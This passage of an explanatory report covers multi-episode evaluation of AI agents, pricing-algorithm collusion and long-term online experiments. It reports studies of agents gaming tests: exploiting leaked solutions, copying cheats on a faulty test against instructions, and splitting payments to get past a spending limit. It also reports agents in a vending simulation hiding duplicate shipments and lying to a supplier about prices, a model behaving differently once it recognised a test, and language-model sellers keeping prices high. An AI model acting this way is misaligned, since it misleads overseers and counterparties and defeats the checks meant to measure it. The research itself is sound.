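From fresh starts, the five versions score within 2.2 points of each other, which is well within the margin of error. In unbroken sessions, they differ by up to 17.6 points. Ordinary training on single tasks did not improve the model's performance in unbroken sessions.

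Most of the improvement came from training the model on single tasks with a long history already in its context. Training it on sequences of tasks added little accuracy beyond that, but the model needed 21–41% less output. It also kept testing its repairs, about 2.7 times per issue, compared with about 1.1 for the untrained model.

In the terms of the previous section, the second part of the reward reveals an incentive to influence later tasks. Here the designers wanted that influence, since an agent that leaves accurate notes helps its successors. This part of the reward made only a small contribution, and the researchers tried the method on only one model, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a stronger learner would find unwanted ways to make later tasks easier.

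### Feedback within a single context

The agents in the experiment above received no scores as they worked. Many deployed agents adjust to feedback such as click counts, error messages or replies from customers. *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes one result, *in-context reward hacking*, in which a model pursues its goal harder with each round of feedback and causes harmful side effects, although nobody retrains it.

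"Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking" describes two mechanisms. In *output refinement*, the model uses feedback to revise what it produces. Suppose an assistant writes a shop's posts and sees how many clicks each one gets. If a slightly exaggerated post does well, the next may exaggerate more, and after ten rounds the posts may be false. In *policy refinement*, the model changes its approach to the task. For instance, an agent that can't make a payment because of a spending limit might learn to split it into smaller payments.

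In Pan and colleagues' experiments, both effects increased with more rounds of feedback. A one-round test would therefore understate them, and two models could match in the first round yet differ by the tenth. Neither better instructions nor larger models solved the problem. Pan and colleagues recommend testing with more rounds, simulating several feedback loops at once, and adding unusual events. The models they used are now several generations old, so their advice about testing is more useful today than the rates they measured.

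A more recent example comes from a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results. They had set up the SWE-Bench Pro software incorrectly, so agents could find the projects' later history, which contained the reference solutions. Agents discovered this during the first tasks of a session and were solving 100% of the issues by the third task. The fresh-start runs had the same flaw, but no agent exploited it there, because each reset erased what the agent had found out.

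### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share a workspace can also learn from what other agents leave there. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in which cheating spread this way. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. Agents had instructions not to write code that targets particular tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, usually by adding code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

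Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from OpenAI. Working alone, it cheated in 7% of cases. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. An automatic check labeled any program in the record as "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Other models reacted to different degrees. In one experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

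| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

With 78 agents in each condition, the difference between 9% and 17% could easily be chance. A tester who saw only the first column might well prefer GPT-4.1 to Terra, but after a single accepted cheat GPT-4.1 cheated far more often. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The models' ranking may depend on the setup, though, since Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5.

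Luna's 44% cheating rate with no cheat in view is far above the 7% rate for agents working alone. Vaid traced most of this increase to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents that did not read it.

An accepted cheat might spread because it looks like permission or because it supplies a working method. The evidence supports both. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68% even though the code was still available, which suggests that permission matters. The method seems to matter too, because 68% is still high and, in another experiment, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected. Catching a cheat therefore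 doesn't end its influence if the code stays in the shared record.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had accepted.

Two of the experiments tested whether the habit carries over to a new task. Agents first saw either an accepted cheat or an empty record, then worked on a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen the cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the effect disappeared. The rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance.

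Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nobody labeled any submission as accepted. Three rounds after the first cheat became visible, the share of cheaters reached 30% in networks without warnings, compared with 12% in networks where honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and other agents 2%. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The spread evidently depends heavily on the problem. All the problems in these experiments were programming tasks with a single faulty test.

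### A year of running a simulated business

Simulated businesses run much longer than any of these sessions, but each is one long task with one score at the end. Froger and colleagues instead gave agents many separate tasks, each of which also had a score from a fresh start. An agent may earn little in a simulated business because it lost track of its plans over the months, which short tests would miss, or because it bargained badly from the first day, which short tests would show.

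Early models could lose track during long tasks. In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee, each of which was simple on its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made money in most runs, but every model had runs that went off course after it misread a delivery date or forgot an order. Some of these runs ended in long, irrelevant "meltdown" loops from which the model rarely recovered. The failures were not clearly linked to when the context window filled up.

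Current models do better in a harder version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which gives an agent $500 and a simulated year, with suppliers that may cheat or go out of business and customers who demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515, and Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182. Later that month, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported balances of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

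Astra's balance grew by an average of about $41 a day, and Opus 5.5's by about $24. Andon Labs observes that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline, and get good prices from suppliers. The gaps among the top models may therefore come mostly from small daily differences that add up, and a large enough set of short bargaining tests might have detected those differences.

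Some behavior during the year did depend on carried-over state. In the runs that Andon Labs describes, Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments by mistake, hid them from the suppliers, and wrote this into its notes as a policy. Opus 5.5 had a history of prices from its previous distributor. On day 200, it multiplied those prices by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the distributor had charged the lower amounts.

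A model may also behave differently because it recognizes the test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, summarizes a post by Andon Labs about Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked only 12th on a benchmark where models run a vending machine for a year. The model recalled details of the benchmark from a paper about it. When a supplier closed or a customer complained, it suspected that the problem was staged. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its score may be weak evidence of how it would run a business it believed to be real.

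*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating skill from learning over time. In it, 18 models ran online shops for a simulated year, starting with 100,000 yuan. Fixed rules determine how customers and suppliers respond, so luck plays little part in the results. GPT-5.6 Sol ended with about 1.43 million yuan, although it ranked 16th at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, reached about 416,000 yuan and comes from Alibaba, where most of the researchers work. Four models went bankrupt in some runs.

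The researchers also looked at 8,647 cases in which an agent bought the same item from the same honest supplier again. Each purchase is like a new episode with carried-over state, because the agent could know what it had paid before. Sixteen of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting lower prices as the year went on. A test of single negotiations can't detect this failure, because the agent has no earlier deal to learn from.

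Andon Labs has also begun to test models with real businesses. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five companies with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money in the first 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, and sold nothing. New businesses usually spend money before they earn any, so such a short period favors whichever agent does least. The ranking after a year could be quite different.

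### Several short sessions or one long one

If a long history can hold an agent back, starting again may help even within a single task. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent gains more from continuing its session than from making separate fresh attempts and keeping the best. They used open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly, where an agent can keep improving its answer.

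They measured progress with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of winning a comparison. The value of fresh attempts then has a simple formula. If all attempts are equally likely to be the best, the best of n attempts beats the best of m other attempts with probability n/(n + m). The odds are n to m, and the Elo difference is

400 log₁₀(n/m).

Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds 400 points, whatever the problem. An agent that learns from its earlier work should gain more than that from ten times as many tokens.

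At first, several agents gained points at the 400-point rate or faster. But across 14 problems and four agent systems, every agent had fallen below that rate by the time it had used 100 million tokens. On a shape-packing problem, the agent Kimi Code fell below it at about 38 million tokens, which suggested splitting a 100-million-token budget into three sessions. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points, or about 89%.

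Liu and colleagues hypothesize that an agent commits to an approach early and then only refines it, so a fresh session gives it another chance to choose an approach. Finding the best session length still requires measuring the agent on the specific problem.

In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe their trial of a system called CORAL, which made its last improvement after 231 million tokens but kept running to a billion. In 98% of the trial's final 1,500 sessions, the agents did nothing but declare the work finished. Restarting them did not help because each agent resumed the conversation in which it had already decided to stop.

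In Zhang and colleagues' own system, no agent keeps its conversation. The surrounding software stores the best programs and measured results, and gives each new agent only what it needs. On all four large programming tasks tested, this system was behind the best competing system after a quarter of the token budget but ahead at the end. These were single runs, and the competing systems differed in other ways, so the reversal can't be attributed to discarding conversations alone.

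Such results don't carry over directly to a queue of different tasks. Keeping the best of three sessions works because all three attempt the same problem and someone can score the answers. In a queue, every task counts, and a reset discards useful knowledge. In Froger and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro solved six percentage points more SWE-Bench Pro issues with resets, but wrote about 2.5 times as much output per issue. For GPT-5.4, resets increased output by about a quarter and made almost no difference to the average solve rate.

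## Pricing algorithms that meet the same rivals repeatedly

The agents in the previous section mostly carried over their own notes and files. A pricing algorithm also faces rivals who may base their next prices on what it charged in the last period. If each pricing period counts as an episode, past prices can affect later episodes, so a price that loses money in one period can be the best one over a year.

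### One day of competition and a thousand

Suppose two shops sell similar products, and each chooses a high or a low price every morning. The table shows one shop's profit for the day.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges high | $10 | $3 |
| Shop charges low | $14 | $6 |

If the shops compete for only one day, each shop earns more at the low price, whatever its rival charges. So both charge the low price and earn $6 each, although each would earn $10 if both charged the high price. The pair of low prices is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither shop can gain by changing only its own price. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, which *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) also uses as a model of price competition.

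If the shops meet every day, each can make its price depend on the other's past behavior. Under a *grim trigger* strategy, a shop charges the high price until its rival cuts, and then charges the low price forever. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow. Against a grim trigger, keeping the high price is worth 10/(1 − δ), while cutting is worth 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ). The high price is at least as good if

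δ ≥ (14 − 10)/(14 − 6) = ½.

In general, δ must be at least (D − C)/(D − P), where C is the daily profit when both charge high, D is the profit from undercutting, and P is the profit when both charge low. The threat is credible because once both shops charge the low price, neither gains by raising its price alone.

Shops that reprice daily easily meet this condition. With a discount rate of 10% a year, δ is about 0.9997 per day. Software can strengthen the threat further. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that when an algorithm detects a price cut quickly, the undercutting firm has little time to profit from it.

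Charging the low price every day is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites the folk theorem, a game theory result showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes. The theorem doesn't predict which of these outcomes a pair of learning algorithms will reach.

### Identical prices, different responses to a cut

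A stubborn rule charges the high price every day, whatever the rival does. Two shops that both use it will charge the high price forever, and so will two shops that both use the grim trigger. The rules differ only in how they respond to a price cut. A shop that undercuts a stubborn rival earns $14 a day from then on, while a shop that undercuts a grim-trigger rival earns $14 once and $6 a day afterward.

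The two markets produce identical price records, so a longer record doesn't help tell their pricing rules apart. Real records do contain some price cuts, but a rival that then cuts its own price may be responding to the same fall in costs or demand rather than to the first cut. The clearest test is to force one algorithm to cut its price and see how its rival responds.

The difference matters to economists because many of them use the word *collusion* only for high prices sustained by reward and punishment. A seller whose software follows the stubborn rule is making a mistake that any rival can exploit, so it might soon replace the software. Antitrust law usually targets explicit agreements between firms, so it may not cover algorithms that arrive at either rule on their own.

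### Calvano's simulated duopoly

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran this test in a simulated market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. The equilibrium price for a single period is about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximizes the sellers' joint profit, is about 1.93. If both charge the monopoly price, a seller that cuts its price to 1.66 earns about 22% more for one period. A grim trigger would deter this cut if δ were at least about 0.4, and the researchers used 0.95.

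Each seller used Q-learning with a choice of 15 prices. Its table held 3,375 estimates of long-run profit, one for each price it could charge after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. After each period, it updated one estimate:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the new pair of prices),

where α is the learning rate. The sellers chose prices at random at first, then experimented less and less. They could not communicate, had no information about demand, and had no instructions to cooperate. A session ended when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which took about 850,000 periods on average in a typical setting.

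The researchers measured the result by the *profit gain*,

(average profit − equilibrium profit) / (monopoly profit − equilibrium profit),

which is 0 under one-period competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. Depending on the learning settings, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the main setting it was 85%, and it fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

The researchers then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, after which it returned to its learned strategy. The rival cut its price in response, and in most cases both prices had climbed back after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically reduced the seller's discounted profits by 3–4%. After a small forced cut, both sellers charged even less in the next period. This is consistent with punishment, since a system simply drifting back to its usual prices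 would not be expected to cut them further.

Two control experiments supported this interpretation. Sellers that had no access to past prices, and so could not punish, earned only slightly more than the equilibrium profit. Profit gains also shrank when future profits counted for less, falling to 16% at a discount factor of δ = 0.35. Some of that 16% may come from rounding, since the nearest available price above the equilibrium would give a gain of 12%.

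### Whether the punishment deters

Later work distinguishes *genuine* collusion, which a reward-and-punishment scheme sustains, from *spurious* collusion, in which the algorithms merely fail to discover that undercutting pays.

Douglas and colleagues show how spurious collusion can arise between bandit algorithms, which track only the average profit from each of their own prices and don't observe rivals. Two identical algorithms that make no random choices always try the same price on the same day. In the example of the two shops, each algorithm records $10 after a high price and $6 after a low one. It never records the $14 from undercutting, so it settles on the high price. Douglas and colleagues prove that such pairs always end up at the high price, while pairs that keep experimenting randomly at a steady rate never do in the long run.

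In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) find that something similar can happen with Q-learning sellers that can see past prices. If both happen to charge the high price the whole time they are experimenting, they never learn that undercutting is profitable, and the high price becomes permanent. The competitive price can become permanent in the same way, so identical algorithms can settle on either price depending on early chance choices.

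An October 2026 audit raised further doubts about Calvano's mechanism. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market, switched learning off and repeated the forced price cut. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, close to the original result. They then ran several tests that were not in the original study.

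When a seller was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival usually cut its own price, just as it did after an undercut. This doesn't rule out punishment, because a strategy can punish any departure from the agreed price, including an increase. But in 914 pairs of sellers, every possible starting point led back to the same prices or the same repeating cycle, so prices would have returned to their high level after any disturbance. The sellers also responded badly to a real threat of punishment. When they faced a scripted grim-trigger rival that began with the high price, 77% of them undercut it within four periods, and it never charged the high price again.

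The most damaging test was to calculate the best possible response to each seller's frozen strategy. Switching to that response would have raised the other seller's discounted profit by an average of 17.5%. In all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one seller could have gained by switching.

A longer plan can be profitable even if a one-period price cut isn't. After the forced cut, the seller returns to its learned strategy, which has had little training at such unusual prices. A seller that plans ahead can choose each later price by considering how its rival will react, and never has to return to the learned strategy.

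This result conflicts with the original study, in which Calvano and colleagues reported that about half their sessions in the main setting reached an equilibrium and saw little room for even a very smart opponent to exploit the trained sellers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original calculation checked single price changes but not whole plans. They also trained their sellers on a different schedule, for a fixed two million periods with a restart from random prices every 10,000. When they retrained five pairs using the original stopping rule, the best response still gained 10.4%, though five pairs are too few for a precise estimate. The forced cut therefore shows only that one particular deviation is unprofitable, which is much weaker evidence than showing that the punishment would deter a competent rival.

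Customers pay the high price in either case, but the cause affects how easily the price falls. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso turned off the sellers' learning and matched them with partners from other training runs, the average price fell from 67% of the way between the equilibrium and monopoly prices to 13%. Calvano and colleagues had earlier run a similar test with sellers that kept learning. Profit gains dropped from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered as the new partners learned about each other.

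### How fast algorithms learn to charge more

If prices changed every hour, 850,000 periods would take 97 years. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, therefore tested a more modern method, soft actor-critic, in the same market. Its neural networks apply what they learn about one price to nearby prices, whereas Q-learning has to try each combination of prices separately. Some pairs of algorithms reached collusive outcomes within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly pricing.

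However, the average profit gain was only about 30%, and a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36% of the tests. That share is hard to interpret on its own, because it was 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level. A cut can therefore count as unprofitable even when there is no high price for punishment to sustain. When a cut was profitable, the gain was typically just hundredths of a percent.

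Frick also tried another method, proximal policy optimization, which reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods. It was the quickest route to high prices here, but its sellers charged those prices unconditionally, like the stubborn rule, so a rival could easily undercut them.

### Gas stations in Germany

Evidence from real markets is harder to get because firms rarely disclose what software they use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies German gas stations, which must report every price change to a public authority. Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but the researchers had no list of the stations that bought it.

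The researchers inferred that a station had adopted a pricing algorithm from changes in its behavior. According to Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, they used four markers: the number of price changes per day, the speed of response to rivals, and the responses to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each marker, they used a statistical test to find the week with the sharpest change. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

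Adopters might have earned more anyway, for example because they had better managers. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can make adoption cheaper, but its decision to do so shouldn't depend on conditions at any one station.

By this method, adoption raised margins (retail price minus wholesale price) by about 15% on average. But Assad and colleagues found no increase at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, Clark and Ershov found that margins rose only if all the stations adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did.

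These comparisons help rule out other explanations, such as better demand prediction, which should have benefited a station without competitors too. Testing the software at one station would have missed the effect, because it appeared only where algorithms competed with each other.

In the working-paper version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) estimated that margins rose 38% in two-station markets where both stations adopted pricing algorithms, and found no change where only one did. Other papers often quote 28%, the figure from Assad's first draft. Margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted, so a six-month trial would have missed the increase. We would expect a delay if the algorithms had to learn, whereas software that was merely bad at competing should have raised margins at once.

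After both stations adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but not more likely to match an increase. If a rival matches every cut within the hour, undercutting earns extra profit for only an hour. The matching is consistent with punishment for undercutting, but nobody imposed a price cut at these stations as a test, so the reason for it remains uncertain. The researchers also could not see whether competing stations had bought the same software, which might have coordinated their prices. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by the companies involved.

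### Language models as price setters

A language model can set prices without years of training in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into Calvano's market for 300 periods. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the design in detail. In each period, an agent saw prices and its own results from the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

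The team compared two versions of the instructions. One told agents to avoid anything that would undermine profitability, while the other told them that pricing below a competitor can increase sales. Both led to prices above the equilibrium, but the first led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price.

To test whether an agent's notes affected its prices, the researchers returned finished runs to an earlier state and replaced the notes with text expressing concern about a price war. The agent then charged significantly more. Because the experiment changed only the carried-over text, it is better evidence that the notes influence prices than a correlation would be.

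Garra repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Average prices exceeded the equilibrium in 76% of runs with the first version and 29% with the second. Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but did not eliminate overcharging. Deducting the damages a firm could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to the equilibrium. Adding a competitor that priced at random lowered prices the most.

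These experiments gave every seller the same model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) used four models in markets with four sellers and ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods each. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 79% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for DeepSeek Flash. GPT-5 nano had no gain because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that it lost too many customers.

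Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Markets with Gemini were more collusive than expected from each model's results alone, and markets with Claude were less collusive than expected. Gemini opened with the highest prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek in mixed markets, because they charged a few cents less and Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. A company that tested Gemini only against copies of Gemini would therefore overestimate its profits against other models. Lee used each provider's cheapest model with little or no reasoning, so stronger models may behave differently.

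The software around a model can also affect whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical products, a setting where standard learning algorithms usually end up pricing near cost. Agents that read the full price history and set a new price every period could keep prices high when they competed against copies of themselves. Agents that received summaries and, every 25 periods, chose a range of prices and a probability for each moved toward the competitive price. A regulator that examined only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

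### Auditing a seller's records

A regulator can also look for high prices without working out what sustains them. Hartline and colleagues proposed statistical audits of the data a pricing algorithm collects. These audits rely on *regret*, the extra profit a seller would have earned with different prices if its rivals' recorded prices had stayed the same.

Suppose both shops in the earlier example charge the high price for 1,000 days. Each earns $10,000, but the low price would have earned $14,000 against the same rival prices, so each shop's regret is $4,000. The regret is the same for two stubborn shops as for two shops that use grim triggers, because the calculation holds the rival's prices fixed and ignores how the rival would respond. If a shop with a grim-trigger rival defended its high price by saying that a cut would have started a price war, it would in effect be admitting that a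 threat of punishment keeps the price high.

A seller's regret depends on which alternative prices are considered. *External regret* compares the seller's profit with that of the best single fixed price. *Swap regret* considers each price the seller used and asks whether another would have earned more on those days. Suppose two sellers with no costs compete for one customer a day, who will pay up to $10 and buys from the cheaper seller. They set prices in whole dollars and always match each other, charging $10 on 30% of days, $5 on another 30% and $3 on the rest. Each gets half the sales and averages $2.85 a day.

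The best fixed price would be $9, which wins the customer only on the $10 days and averages $2.70. External regret is therefore below zero, and an audit based on it would find nothing wrong. But on the $10 days alone, charging $9 would have earned $9 instead of an average of $5, so swap regret is large. Bichler and colleagues explain that in markets for identical products like this one, two sellers whose swap regret shrinks toward zero must end up near the competitive price, while low external regret still allows high prices.

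To calculate regret, the auditor has to know what the seller would have earned at prices it did not charge. The synchronized algorithms that Douglas and colleagues describe have no record of undercutting a high-priced rival, so the auditor can't work out those earnings from their data alone. The auditor would need a reliable model of demand, or the seller would have to vary its prices at random occasionally. Douglas and colleagues cite a warning from Hartline's team that even access to an algorithm's data and code may not reveal whether it has learned to charge more than the competitive price.

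High regret shows that a seller passed up profitable price cuts, but the cause could be a threat of punishment, poor software or an algorithm that is still learning. A finding of low regret applies only to the rivals and period in the records. At the German stations, for example, an audit of the first year after adoption would have covered the time before margins rose.

A regulator has to run an algorithm to learn how it would respond to a price cut that nobody has made. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them. Authorities could use the tests by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, which run on a frozen copy of the algorithm that no longer learns. These tests include unfamiliar rivals, forced price increases and a search for the most profitable deviation. The authority would have to repeat the tests if the algorithm keeps learning after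 its release.

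## Long-running experiments on online platforms

A regulator can freeze a pricing algorithm, copy it and restart it as often as a test requires, but nobody can do that with the people who use a website. Users remember earlier visits, so a change to the site may affect them differently after a year than on the first day. The most direct way to find out whether it does is to run the old and new versions side by side for a year.

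Online companies compare versions of a product with A/B tests, which assign users at random to one version or the other. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) collects what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities know about these tests. Large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tests a year, and a typical test lasts between three days and three months. The companies care more about results over quarters and years, but they usually have to infer those results from the short tests.

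### What Google's users learned about ads

Google's search advertising team wanted to know whether the ads people see today change how they respond to ads months later. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, call a learned tendency to ignore ads *ads blindness* and a learned willingness to click on them *ads sightedness*.

Running an ordinary A/B test for longer doesn't isolate this learning. Suppose that for three months one group sees the usual search page and another sees a page with more ads. By the end, the second group clicks on a smaller share of its ads. Part of that drop is learned, but part is immediate, perhaps because the extra ads are less relevant, and would show up in anyone's first search on the page with more ads. Measuring how much the gap grows over the three months doesn't separate the two parts, because the immediate effect also varies with the season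 and with Google's other updates. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that small variations of this kind can hide the learned effect, and that correcting for them with a statistical model proved basically impossible.

An experiment with a *post-period* can test whether seeing a different page for months changes how users behave later. First, both groups see page A for a while, to confirm that they behave alike. Then one group sees page B for several months while the other stays on page A. Finally, in the post-period, both groups see page A again. They now get the same page on the same days, so any difference in their behavior must come from what they saw earlier.

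A post-period gives no result until the treatment ends. To follow the learning as it happens, the team added a group whose members change every day. Each morning, the system draws a new random sample from a large pool of users who otherwise see page A, and shows them page B for that day only. The team compares this sample with the group that has already seen page B for months.

In an invented example, long-term users of page A click on 3.0% of their ads on day 90, one-day visitors to page B click on 2.8%, and long-term users of page B click on 2.5%. The immediate effect is 2.8 − 3.0 = −0.2 percentage points, and the learned effect is 2.5 − 2.8 = −0.3 percentage points. An ordinary test would measure only their sum, −0.5.

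Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, give the reasoning in symbols. On day t, the average for the long-term users of page B is

α + βₜ + τ + δₜ,

where α is a baseline, βₜ is the effect of that particular day, τ is the immediate effect of page B and δₜ is what users have learned. The average for the one-day group is α + βₜ + τ. Subtracting it leaves δₜ. Even if the immediate effect differs from one day to the next, it cancels, because both groups see page B on the same day.

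Google's team tested ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then more slowly, approaching a new level along a roughly exponential curve. Users who had been seeing poor ads learned to ignore ads in general, while those who had been seeing good ads learned to click more. These learned effects were strong on smartphones, and Google cut advertising on its mobile search page by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut benefited both users and the business, although more ads might have looked better in a short test.

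The team tracked users by cookies, small files that let a site recognize a browser. Someone who clears them looks like a new user, so a long study follows only the browsers that keep theirs. Hohnhold and colleagues don't think the measured learning is peculiar to those browsers, because ad quality reliably predicted it and there is no obvious reason for ad quality to predict a quirk of cookies. But they had few data points, because each study took about three months, and they found it much harder to predict reactions to changes in page design.

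The daily group also requires a large pool of users and changes to the testing software. At Microsoft, Sadeghi and colleagues instead measured how the gap between the two ordinary groups changed from an early period to a later one. This method is easier to run and can detect smaller effects, but it counts a seasonal change in the immediate effect as learning. Sadeghi's team considers large errors of this kind rare, while the Google team saw them as the main obstacle.

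One of Microsoft's tests shows why learning matters even over a few days. On the msn.com homepage, the company replaced a button for Outlook.com, its email website, with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose 28%, and clicks on the page overall rose 4.7%. But the increase in button clicks shrank rapidly each day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people kept clicking because they expected the old website, then gave up. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying them further.

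### How an early gain can become a loss

The split between immediate and learned effects also explains why a result can change sign. On social media, according to the experts, the effect of a new ranking on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. Suppose three changes each raise activity by 1% on the first day, and users' learned reactions then build up at that speed. If those reactions eventually lower activity by 0.5, 1.1 and 2 percentage points, the first change still raises activity in the long run, but the other two reduce it.

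| Time since the change | Final reaction −0.5 | Final reaction −1.1 | Final reaction −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | +1.00% | +1.00% | +1.00% |
| Two weeks | +0.86% | +0.70% | +0.45% |
| One month | +0.75% | +0.45% | 0 |
| Three months | +0.56% | +0.04% | −0.75% |
| Two years | +0.50% | −0.10% | −1.00% |

All three changes look beneficial after two weeks. The last is harmful from the second month on, and the middle one becomes slightly harmful after more than three months.

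Sigerson and colleagues list several real cases in which the early and late results had opposite signs.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking for a random group | Impressions (items shown) up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
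| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher after a year |
| Bing deliberately worsened its search results | People put more effort into refining their searches | People came back less often |

In the Facebook ranking test, the largest effect came from removing the signals that detect clickbait and "ad farms". A misleading headline can get a click today but make the reader less interested in returning. The Bing test was similar. People who can't find an answer search again, so a company that judged Bing by the number of searches would have mistaken worse results for an improvement. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* observes that, for the same reason, worse results raise a search engine's share of all searches in the short term, even as they drive people to abandon it.

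A short test would also have caused a different mistake in each case. Stopping after a month would have given Facebook a reason to drop signals that were keeping people on the site, and stopping after three weeks would have given YouTube a reason to cancel a change that later increased viewing.

Unlike Google's post-period, these figures don't separate learning from other changes. Over two years, Facebook also altered the rest of its ranking system, the posts on the site changed, and some people joined or left. The late result may partly reflect how the missing signals interacted with a newer system. Still, the four reversals occurred at three companies, and all involved the quality or relevance of what people received.

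### Advertising tests at Pandora and Facebook

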